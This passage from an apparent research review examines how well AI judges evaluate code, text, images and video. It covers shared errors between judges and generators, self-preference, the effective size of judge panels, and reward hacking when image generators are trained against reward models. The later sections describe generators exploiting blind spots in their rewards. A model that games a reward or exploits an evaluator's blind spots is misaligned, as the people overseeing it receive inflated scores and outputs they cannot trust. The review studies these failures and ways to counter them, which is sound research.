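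The Claude 5.5 reviewers could run the code, and in 216 of their 232 rejections they gave either a specific input and its output or a command they had run and its result. Such evidence is hard to produce for a bug that doesn't exist. The models were also newer, so it is unclear how much of the lower false-alarm rate came from running the code.

The difference in false acceptances probably has more to do with the kind of bugs in each study. Jin and Chen used known defects in short functions, while every wrong patch in the Django study had already passed a set of tests, which had removed the easier bugs before review.

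Missing context can cause judges to accept faulty code or reject correct code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined judges' mistakes on single functions. In 37% of false acceptances, the judge overlooked faulty behaviour. In another 32%, it lacked the context to determine that a working solution needed particular elements from the surrounding code. Judges also rejected some correct functions because they used code not shown to the judge. A reviewer that can search the repository should make fewer of the mistakes caused by missing context.

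### Comparing a patch with a known answer

A judge can also compare code with a solution that people have already accepted. Bowen Shen tested this on merge conflicts, which arise when two developers change the same lines in different ways, in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (July 2026). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the conflict, a proposed resolution, and the resolution the developer had chosen. It had to decide whether the proposal was an acceptable match in meaning, even if the text differed.

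On 292 resolutions that people had labelled, the judge accepted 117 of the 181 acceptable ones and none of the 111 unacceptable ones. Its precision (the share of accepted resolutions that were acceptable) was therefore 100%, and its recall (the share of acceptable resolutions that it accepted) was 64.6%. This makes the judge useful as a gate if rejected resolutions go to a person, but less useful for measuring a generator, because it counts more than a third of acceptable resolutions as failures.

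The judge's perfect precision on the 292 resolutions may not carry over to other generators, because those resolutions came from older merge tools. When the judge graded resolutions written by language models, it accepted four of the five that a simple program had flagged as structurally invalid. Three of the five did not parse as Java. A developer should therefore also run the parser, which takes little compute and catches such errors reliably.

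Comparing a patch with one accepted solution can also penalise valid alternatives. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2025) describes a way to reduce this problem at Google. For each bug, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the bug report and the official fix. One developer edits the draft, a second confirms the edits, and the judge then uses the rubric for every patch proposed for that bug.

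The researchers had found that human raters need a shared rubric too. When three raters judged 52 patches using rubrics they had each written, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.31. Three new raters who used a set of agreed rubrics reached 0.66.

The judge was tested on 115 patches for 48 bugs, all of which had passed a test that reproduced the bug. Three people rated each patch using the edited rubric and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. They found 71 of the patches invalid. The table compares the judge's verdicts with that consensus for different kinds of guidance.

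| What the judge received | Cohen's kappa | Valid patches accepted | Accepted patches that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric edited by people | 0.57 | 93% | 65% |
| Unedited draft rubric | 0.38 | 66% | 60% |
| Unedited rubric without a fixed template | 0.29 | 82% | 51% |
| Official fix, no rubric | 0.39 | 84% | 56% |

Editing helped mostly by making the rubric less strict. Developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, and most edits removed text, such as a requirement that only the official fix would meet. The judge still accepted 22 of the 71 invalid patches (31%). The human raters had initially disagreed on 14 of these 22. The judge's kappa was 0.75 on the 81 patches where the raters had agreed from the start.

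The raters and the judge used the same rubric, so a mistake in the rubric could lead both to the same wrong verdict without lowering their agreement. The method also takes a lot of work for a single pull request, because two people must study the bug before the judge can start, and it needs an official fix. It suits a benchmark better, where one rubric can be used for hundreds of patches.

### Faults that the patch does not show

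Without a reference solution, a reviewer may be unable to see why a patch is wrong. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tested this at Meta with code changes written by an AI agent, using hidden tests to determine whether each change was correct. They first gave a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 the official change as a reference, then had another model compare the judge's verdicts with the test results on training examples and rewrite its prompt. On 85 new tasks, 13 of which the agent had failed, this raised the judge's chance-corrected agreement with the tests from 0.36 to 0.60. The measure, Scott's pi, is similar to Cohen's kappa.

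Without seeing the official change, the judge accepted every patch under its original prompt. With a prompt rewritten in the same way as before, it caught 5 of 13 failures in another set of 85 tasks. A model that knew the test results then looked in the patches for an explanation of each result, and found none for 12 of the 13 failures.

Two teams of engineers did no better. They judged 56 patches from the title, summary and changed code, spending about five minutes on each. Of the 36 patches that had failed the hidden tests, one team called three incorrect and the other four. Of the 20 correct patches, they recognised only 12 and 9 respectively. More time and access to the repository might have helped, but the result suggests that replacing the model with a person would not fix a review limited to the changed lines.

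Shahidi and colleagues also compared judges with engineers' decisions to merge or abandon changes from an agent that makes software run faster. On 43 recent changes, a judge with a rewritten prompt accepted 18 of the 20 that engineers had merged and rejected 12 of the 23 that they had abandoned. The previous judge accepted 12 of the merged changes and rejected 11 of the abandoned ones. The researchers had used 26 of the 43 changes to choose the new prompt. On the other 17, the new judge accepted all eight merged changes and rejected five of the nine abandoned ones.

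However, abandonment is a noisy sign of bad code. Reviewers gave reasons for abandoning 57 of the changes after review, and only 27 of those reasons concerned a problem visible in the code. Other reasons included that the change duplicated another one or that a program had closed it for being old. A judge cannot predict such decisions from the code alone, and tuning its prompt to predict them could introduce irrelevant rules.

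### Whether a review improves the final code

A review improves the code only if the patch's author acts on it. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) tested the process from first patch to revision on 12 real issues from five projects. Either GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a patch, and the other model reviewed it. The model that wrote the patch then decided which comments to accept and could revise its work. Hidden tests checked the patch before the review and after any revision.

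Forty of the 48 planned runs finished. Four patches passed the tests both before and after the review, and 36 failed both times, so the review did not change any patch's test result.

The set-up gave the reviewer little chance to help. It saw only part of the patch, had one turn, and could not use tools. For nine of the 12 issues, the models saw only the title, so that they would not see information people had added after the fix. All 30 finished runs on those issues failed, but a reviewer can hardly work out requirements that are missing from its input. Only six failed runs had a fuller description, which is too few to show that reviews don't help. The reviews may also have improved the code in ways that the tests did not measure.

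### Longer changes

Most of these experiments used short code. The official fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average. An earlier METR study examined changes that averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks, and METR's staff reviewed the code themselves. Neither study included a model judge.

The largest reported effect of length comes from *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), which tested models as reviewers of pull requests. Their F1 scores were 0.66 to 0.80 on small changes and 0.04 to 0.07 on changes of more than 50 lines. But much of this gap may have causes other than length. The test combined artificial examples with real pull requests, which were about 20 times larger and also contained formatting changes and interactions between files that the artificial examples lacked. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 on the artificial examples and 0.07 on the real ones.

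*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a whole program always satisfied a stated property. The base model detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines, but only 30.4% in those of 101 to 200 lines. Its accuracy on programs without a violation stayed fairly stable as programs got longer. Training on records of how buggy programs run raised the detection rates to 91.7% and 57.1%. If models reviewing code changes behave the same way, longer changes would lead to more false acceptances without a matching rise in false alarms, so developers might not notice the problem.

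Long input also makes it harder for models to write fixes. Raju, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*, gave models about 64,000 tokens of code that included all the relevant files. Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5 nano fixed none. Agents that solved such tasks usually broke the problem into steps and worked with fewer than 30,000 tokens at a time. A reviewer that opens only the files it needs might do better than one that receives everything at once, but the study used small models and did not test reviewing.

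Splitting a large change into small pieces is an obvious remedy, but it can hide problems that involve several pieces. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found a similar trade-off in pull requests where review had missed bugs. Large pull requests spread reviewers' attention too thin, but very small ones were not the safest either, possibly because they gave too little context.

A single verdict also becomes less informative as a change grows. Suppose a reviewer has a 55% chance of finding each defect, and a large change contains three independent defects. The reviewer finds at least one of them 91% of the time, so it will usually reject the change correctly. It finds all three only 17% of the time, so if the author fixes only the reported defects, the change will probably still be faulty. For long changes, the share of defects found therefore matters more than the share of faulty changes rejected.

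None of these studies compares how well a current model with access to the repository finds the same defect in a short change and in a long one. The error rates of the Claude 5.5 reviewers therefore may not hold for changes of hundreds or thousands of lines, which take people the longest to review.

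## Do judges share the errors of the models they judge?

Language models often get the same questions wrong, even when they come from different companies. A judge that shares an error with a generator will probably accept the flawed output, and adding more judges may not help much. Most of the evidence comes from text. The few results for images and video suggest a similar pattern, but they hardly address whether a judge misses the particular flaws of a related generator.

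### Preference and shared errors

Three problems can lead a judge to score a generator's outputs too highly. Self-preference is when a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias toward related models, such as the judge's successors or models built on the same base. Shared errors occur when the judge and generator are wrong on the same cases.

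A judge that favors images from its own model family can still detect every flaw in them. Suppose it adds half a point to each of those images. Comparisons with other generators become unfair, and an image just below the pass mark may pass. But the order of images from any one generator stays the same, so a developer could still use the judge to pick the best of eight. With a shared error, the judge misses the flaw itself. If a generator draws clocks with impossible hands and the judge cannot read clocks, the judge may give such an image full marks, even if it has no preference for the generator.

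For text, the size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose judge and generator would each get a share *p* of the same questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. When the generator is wrong, the judge is also wrong with probability

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*).

If a judge and the model it judges are each wrong on 20% of questions, the judge is also wrong on 20% of the questions the model gets wrong when their errors are independent, and on 60% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% in both cases, so it does not reveal the difference.

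Shared training data could cause a judge to make the same errors as the model it judges, because both may learn the same false fact or the same wrong idea of how an object moves. Two models with the same image encoder may lose the same details. The overlap could be largest when one model is both the judge and the model being judged, as when OpenAI uses the same model to write and review code.

*Grid2Matrix* (2026), a test of how well vision-language models read the cells of a grid, gives evidence that encoders contribute to shared errors. Qwen3-VL models of different sizes had mostly the same blind spots, probably because their encoders, though different in size, shared a design and training data. Training an encoder together with a language model made the encoder more accurate, but many of the original blind spots remained. A larger judge may therefore miss the same things as a smaller model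 from the same family, although reading a grid is much simpler than judging a picture.

Image generators also share weaknesses. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that none of the generators it tested could reproduce a plain white background on documents, while another blind spot appeared only in the generator Kandinsky. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), which covers both vision-language models and image generators, includes simple tasks that were hard for every model. But a judge doesn't necessarily share a generator's weaknesses. It may easily notice that a dog has four legs instead of the requested five, even if no generator can draw a five-legged dog.

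### How similar are the mistakes?

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, CAPA, starts with the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. It compares this with two unrelated models of the same accuracy that spread their wrong answers evenly. For questions with *k* options,

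chance agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*k* − 1),

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. CAPA then corrects the observed agreement for chance with the same formula as Cohen's kappa.

For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, CAPA is 0.28.

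Nine judges then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, the correlation between score and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

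The result could arise without favouritism, because a judge that makes the same error as a generator will mark the wrong answer as correct no matter where it came from. The result is also only a correlation, since the researchers could not make a model less similar to a judge without changing the model's abilities.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same trend by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It also found more overlap between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Some of this overlap may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others.

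In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the effect of question difficulty. They estimated how often two models would both fail a question of a given difficulty if their errors were independent, then measured how far actual joint failures exceeded that estimate, giving more weight to those on easy questions. They also measured how often the models chose the same wrong option, adjusting for how tempting each option was.

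Among 18 language models, judges accepted more wrong answers from models they shared more errors with. The correlations for the two measures were 0.51 and 0.52 on new questions from the same benchmark, and 0.44 and 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems. This is the most direct evidence that shared errors lead to false acceptances, but it covers only text with known answers.

Choosing a judge from another model family may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.64 to 0.67, after adjustments for extreme values. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between other models.

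### How many votes a panel is worth

A panel of judges is a common remedy for the errors of a single one. If *n* judges make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by *n*. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of *r*, the variance falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of its original value. The panel is then worth

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

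Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families. The main task used text only. Judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and a verdict was an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes.

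The number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/*r*, so even an unlimited number of such judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes. The table includes two more text tasks.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

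A panel can still help a developer who has no human labels to identify the best judge. On the first task, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, 4.5 points less than the panel. But even when all the judges gave the same answer, which happened on 319 of 1,000 items, they were wrong on 29 of them.

Some of the overlap could reflect unclear items, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. But human disagreement explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy on the first task and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. Giving more accurate judges more weight helped little, even when the correct answers determined the weights.

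*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, July 2026) reported a similar figure for a panel of e-commerce judges. Each judge decided whether a product's description supported a stated property, such as the colour silver. The panel had 21 judges, made by combining seven models from different families with three prompts each. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes.

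Verdicts matched more often within model families than across them. However, each family supplied only one model, so this shows that changing the prompt adds less variety than changing the model, but not how similar two models from the same family are. A panel of three families with one prompt each was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

This panel did beat every individual judge, with an accuracy of 95.0%. The comparison favours the panel, though, because the researchers accepted a label without reviewing it individually whenever the majority vote matched the original label, as it did for 89% of the products. An expert checked 400 of these accepted labels and found that 3% were wrong.

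When judges act as a gate, the correlation between their errors on bad outputs matters most. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) points out that overall similarity measures mix this correlation with the one on good outputs. Suppose two code reviewers each accept 45% of faulty patches, about the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort on the Django patches, and a patch needs approval from both. If their errors were independent, they would let 20% of faulty patches through. With a correlation of 0.39 on those patches, they would let 30% through. No study described here measured this correlation for code reviewers.

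Agreement between model judges can also reflect a standard that people do not share. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of text answers in eight Indian languages. On two subjective qualities, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% as high as agreement among people. On a quality with checkable requirements, the figure was 88%. Averaging more judges moved the scores closer to the judges' shared view rather than to the human one.

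*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made errors on the same items. Possible causes include shared training, reading the rubric too literally, and reluctance to give top marks. Some of the apparent errors may also come from unwritten rules that only the human raters knew. The data could not separate these causes, but if unwritten rules are an important one, writing them down would be a much cheaper remedy than adding another judge.

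### Self-preference and family preference

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language judges favor particular models. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 images, and each then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human captions as a reference and once without.

A judge may score its own captions highly because it scores all captions generously or because its own are good. The researchers therefore put all the judges' average scores on a common scale. For each generator, they then calculated how many standard deviations each judge's score was above or below the average of the 12 judges. They call the result for a model's own captions its philautia score, after the Greek word for self-love.

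All 12 models had positive scores, with and without references. With references, InternVL2.5-8B scored highest, at 3.02, while GPT-4o scored 0.55. The maximum possible score with 12 judges is about 3.3, so almost no other judge rated InternVL's captions as highly as InternVL did. The score does not show how many points InternVL added to its own rating, because a small difference can produce a high score if the other judges agree closely.

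The study also found preferences within two families. Four models built on Qwen gave each other 12 scores, nine of which were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision, perhaps because they reused some of its components or training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also favoured each other.

Self-preference and shared errors can overlap. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most other judges gave the caption less than their usual score, but Gemini gave it full marks. It may have misread the picture the same way when writing the caption and when judging it. The philautia score uses the average of all 12 judges' scores as its measure of quality, so it would count this as self-preference and would miss an error that all 12 made.

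A weighted average of five judges had a philautia (self-preference) score of only 0.15. It agreed with people slightly more than GPT-4o did on one set of captions and slightly less on another. Averaging can therefore cancel preferences that differ between models, but not errors that the models share.

Studies of text that control for answer quality find smaller and more varied self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's bias as the win rate it gives its own answers minus the win rate three outside models give them. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, but the outside models preferred them 54.5% of the time, so its bias was slightly negative. The bias was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version.

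Writing style accounted for part of the bias. When another model rewrote both sets of answers in the same lively style, the bias of base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. The outside models agreed with people on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so they measure quality imperfectly and may share some of the judge's errors.

Some judges are biased against their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 judges on pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three had no clear bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers.

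*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, October 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. The analysis separated three effects: how attractive each writer's text was to all the models, how much each model favoured model-written text in general, and any extra preference each model had for its own text.

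That extra own-model preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it was not clearly different from zero. The study would probably have detected a difference of five points, but not one of three or less. None of the five models is newer than 2024. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and acknowledges that the question bears on its business.

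The models' shared preference for model-written text was much larger than their preference for their own text. They chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. A panel of these models could cancel out their small self-preference, but its choices would still differ greatly from people's.

These results do not rule out family preference. The reanalysis included only one pair of models from the same company, and Żatuchin cites other text studies that found family preferences of 3 to 12 points. The size and direction of these biases evidently depend on the model and the task, so developers have to measure them for the judge they use.

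### One model that draws and judges

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one model, BAGEL, as both generator and judge in UniCorn, a method for training image generators. BAGEL wrote 5,000 prompts, drew eight images for each, and scored the images from 0 to 10 with a rubric for each type of prompt. It then trained on the best images, its own verdicts, descriptions of its images, and pairs in which a better image replaced a worse one.

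The idea relies on BAGEL being better at recognising a good image than at drawing one. As a test, the researchers had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, prepare the training data instead. The table compares the results on three image-generation benchmarks and on UniCycle, a test the researchers designed.

| Training | TIIF (following prompts) | WISE (world knowledge) | OneIG (general) | UniCycle |
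|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (BAGEL) | 71.4 | 50.0 | 36.1 | 36.6 |
| BAGEL as its own judge | 73.8 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 46.5 |
| Data from Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.4 | 54.0 | 44.9 | 40.0 |

BAGEL improved using its own judgments, despite any errors it makes both as a judge and as a generator. Its judgments worked almost as well as the larger model's on the three established benchmarks. The method also raised the WISE score of Janus-Pro from 35 to 42. Janus-Pro combines the components for understanding and drawing images more closely than BAGEL does, so the gains do not depend on BAGEL's separation of the two.

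But average scores do not show which flaws remain. BAGEL could get better at drawing the right number of objects and still draw and accept impossible shadows. The larger model may also have missed some of the same flaws, so similar results from the two judges do not rule out blind spots in BAGEL.

UniCycle is even less able to reveal a shared error. The model being tested draws an image from a prompt and then answers questions about that image. An outside language model compares the answers with the prompt and the expected answers, without seeing the image. If the prompt asks for seven frogs and the tested model draws six but counts seven, the tested model passes. The self-judged version's lead of 6.5 points could therefore come from better images, from better reading of them, or from drawing and reading mistakes that cancel out.

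To find the errors that BAGEL's roles as generator and judge share, people would have to mark the flaws in its images. Researchers could then check whether BAGEL misses more of these flaws than an outside judge does.

### Direct evidence from images, video and sound

*Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels* (Shu, 2026) reports correlated errors among seven vision-language judges from different companies. In 61.5% of the errors analysed, the judge was also wrong without the image. Much of the overlap may therefore come from the written answers the judges were comparing, not from a shared failure to see something in the image.

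Judges can also make different errors, which makes it useful to combine them. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), several judges marked passages they considered false in texts written by vision-language models. In all four languages tested, the passages marked by at least two judges matched the false passages better than those marked by any single judge. Adding probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did not improve results overall because their errors overlapped too much with the judges' errors.

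The earlier test of prompts that change partway through gives a rough estimate of how correlated judges' errors are on generated video. The three judges agreed with each other on over 90% of the videos, but would have agreed on only about 74% if their errors were independent. This implies an error correlation of about 0.7, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.25 independent ones. The estimate may overstate the correlation, because the judges saw less of each video than the annotator did and two of them were versions of the same model.

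There is even less evidence on audio judges. Speech judges preferred richer wording much more than people did, but that result is an average over five judges, so it does not show how often two of them misjudge the same recording.

All these results concern overlap between judges, so the case for choosing a judge unrelated to the generator still rests mainly on evidence from text, where both models can answer the same question. For images, researchers would have to compare how often judges miss flaws in the outputs of different generators. For example, a judge might miss 60% of the flaws in images from a related generator and 50% of those in images from other generators. If unrelated judges miss 55% and 50% of the same flaws, half of the ten-point difference probably comes from flaws that are harder for any judge to see. Only the other five points would suggest that the judge shares errors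 with the related generator.

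## Training a generator against a judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in evaluation, because the generator learns from them. In experiments with images, video and speech, generators usually improved on whatever the reward model measured, but other qualities often stayed poor or got worse. Images became more colourful but still contained distorted objects, and a voice became easier to transcribe but duller to listen to. Better reward models reduced these problems, although several studies relied on other models to confirm the improvement.

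### How scores change the generator

One widely used training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers that build on its first use with image generators. The generator produces several outputs for the same prompt, and the reward model scores them. A program then calculates for each output

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

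The program adjusts the generator to make outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, then repeats with new prompts. It limits the size of each adjustment, and many versions also penalise the generator for moving too far from where it started.

If four videos score 2, 3, 3 and 4, their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Scores of 2.9, 3, 3 and 3.1 give the same advantages, so a tiny difference in score can affect training as much as a large one. When the four videos are equally good, the generator learns from whatever noise or shortcut separated their scores. When all four scores are identical, it learns nothing from the group, even if some videos contain flaws that the reward model missed.

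Many image and video generators start from random noise and remove it step by step. To use GRPO with them, the training program adds some randomness to each step so that it can try different outputs and calculate how likely each one was. Other methods calculate how small changes to an output would alter its score, and use this to adjust the generator directly towards higher scores, without comparing outputs within a group.

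This kind of training can greatly improve the quality being measured. Liu and colleagues report that the first image generator trained with GRPO went from 59% to 92% accuracy at drawing written text. They also describe typical signs of reward hacking late in training, when scores keep rising while the images develop artifacts, oversaturated colours and a uniform style. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues point out that a generator rewarded by an AI judge learns another model's approximation of what people want, including its blind spots.

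### Training on one image reward at a time

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on three rewards separately. HPS predicts which images people will prefer and tends to favour attractive ones. Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are in the image. ORM is a vision-language model trained to decide whether an image matches its prompt. A fourth run combined HPS with Grounding DINO.

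The researchers tracked eight automatic measures, including the rewards, over about 3,000 training steps. Training with Grounding DINO or ORM as the reward steadily raised that reward's score, while measures of human preference, beauty and image quality fell. Training with HPS raised scores for preference and beauty but lowered those for showing the right objects. Shortly after 1,200 steps, the measures for the HPS run began to collapse. Three measures that the researchers had not used as rewards did not improve consistently in any run.

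The images had obvious problems, so the evidence that they got worse is not limited to lower scores on automatic measures, which are imperfect too. Training on HPS produced oversaturated colours, while training on Grounding DINO or ORM produced simple scenes built around a few easily recognised objects. Under every reward, some images contained distortions, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

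An automatic measure of artifacts did not improve meaningfully in any run, so training did not remove the distortions. The evidence that training made them more common is mainly example images.

To test whether the rewards penalised such distortions, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which people had identified visible artifacts in one image and none in the other. The table shows how eight existing rewards and ArtifactReward, which the researchers developed, scored the pairs. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

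| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Flawed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

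Rewards with similar accuracy can have very different effects in training. ORM and Grounding DINO gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs, and rated the clean image higher in about three quarters of the rest. Training on them gives the generator little signal to remove distortions, but seldom rewards distortions. HPS never gave a tie and its choices were close to random, so it often rewards the flawed image. MANIQA and Aesthetic Score rated the flawed image higher in about 60% of pairs, more often than chance would explain, so training on either might make distortions more common.

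### Adding a reward for artifacts

ArtifactReward uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, and asks it whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

probability of "no" / (probability of "yes" + probability of "no").

Hong and colleagues left the model unchanged and improved the question, using about 200 labelled images. A program collected images the model misjudged, generated new wordings based on those mistakes, and kept the wordings that best separated clean images from flawed ones. One resulting question mentions irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the labelled images overlap with the 202 test pairs, accuracy on new images is probably lower than the reported 80%.

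The researchers then repeated the training with ArtifactReward added to each of the earlier rewards and to T2I-R1, an existing method that combines four rewards. The table shows GPT-4o's realism scores, from 0 to 1, for images from the versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training reward | Small, without ArtifactReward | Small, with ArtifactReward | Large, without ArtifactReward | Large, with ArtifactReward |
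|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.36 | – | 0.55 | – |
| HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ORM | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

ArtifactReward raised realism in every case. Beauty scores fell in the runs that included HPS, as expected if the images became less saturated.

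The small generator's GPT-4o scores improved under every reward, even without ArtifactReward. Reward hacking therefore doesn't always make the outputs worse overall, since real improvements can outweigh the new flaws. The large generator started from a higher level, and training it on HPS alone made its images less realistic.

### Why combining rewards helped only partly

Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training more stable and produced more balanced gains than either reward alone. But the images were still oversaturated, because training continued to favour improvements in HPS, and some objects were still distorted.

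A combination of rewards can penalise a flaw only if at least one of them detects it. On the artifact pairs, HPS was close to chance and Grounding DINO usually gave a tie, so their sum is a poor measure of artifacts. Using T2I-R1's four rewards instead of those two made the small generator's realism only 0.01 higher, while adding ArtifactReward to the two raised it by about 0.10. A panel of judges with shared errors has a similar problem.

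All these gains are based on scores from other models. GPT-4o, one of the weaker image judges in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, scored the images in the table. Two specially trained judges scored a second benchmark, where the improvements were smaller. People labelled the artifact pairs, but those labels do not measure how much the trained generators improved. The improvement in realism is plausible because ArtifactReward targets a flaw that people confirmed, but its size is uncertain.

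The generator could also learn to exploit ArtifactReward's errors. ArtifactReward ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, so longer training might favour the kinds of artifact it misses.

### Limiting what the generator can exploit

Some remedies restrict the training and leave the reward model unchanged. Liu and colleagues describe GARDO, which penalises outputs whose scores are especially uncertain, because those scores are often inflated. Another method, DDRL, keeps the generator close to a fixed dataset, which limits how far it can drift towards strange outputs that score well.

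Other methods try to keep the generator from producing the same kind of image every time. DiverseGRPO groups the images for a prompt into clusters by similarity and gives each image a bonus inversely proportional to the size of its cluster. If seven of eight images look alike, the eighth gets a bonus seven times as large as each of the others. This increased a measure of variety by 13% to 18% without lowering measured quality.

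DisCo addresses a narrower problem, in which generators give several people in one picture nearly identical faces. It penalises pairs of similar faces, and on one benchmark the share of faces counted as unique rose from below 50% to 98.6%. But because a model measures the similarity, the generator might learn to vary only the features that this model detects. The uncertainty penalty has a similar weakness, because it does nothing about outputs that a reward model scores wrongly but with low uncertainty.

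### Do larger reward models resist hacking?

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) say in *RewardDance* that they have solved reward hacking by using larger reward models. The ByteDance researchers trained reward models with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters. The reward model compares a new image with a reference image for the same prompt. Its score is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. The references are among the best of up to 16 images that the generator produced before it was trained against the reward model.

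The table shows results for ByteDance's image generator Seedream 3.0 and its video generator Seedance 1.0. People scored the images out of 100 by checking whether the key elements of the prompt were present. For videos, the net preference is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the trained generator, minus the share in which they preferred the untrained one.

| Size of reward model | Accuracy on outside image pairs | Human score for images | Net preference for videos |
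|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 74.1 | – |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 74.9 | +28% |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 75.3 | +32% |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 79.5 | +41% |
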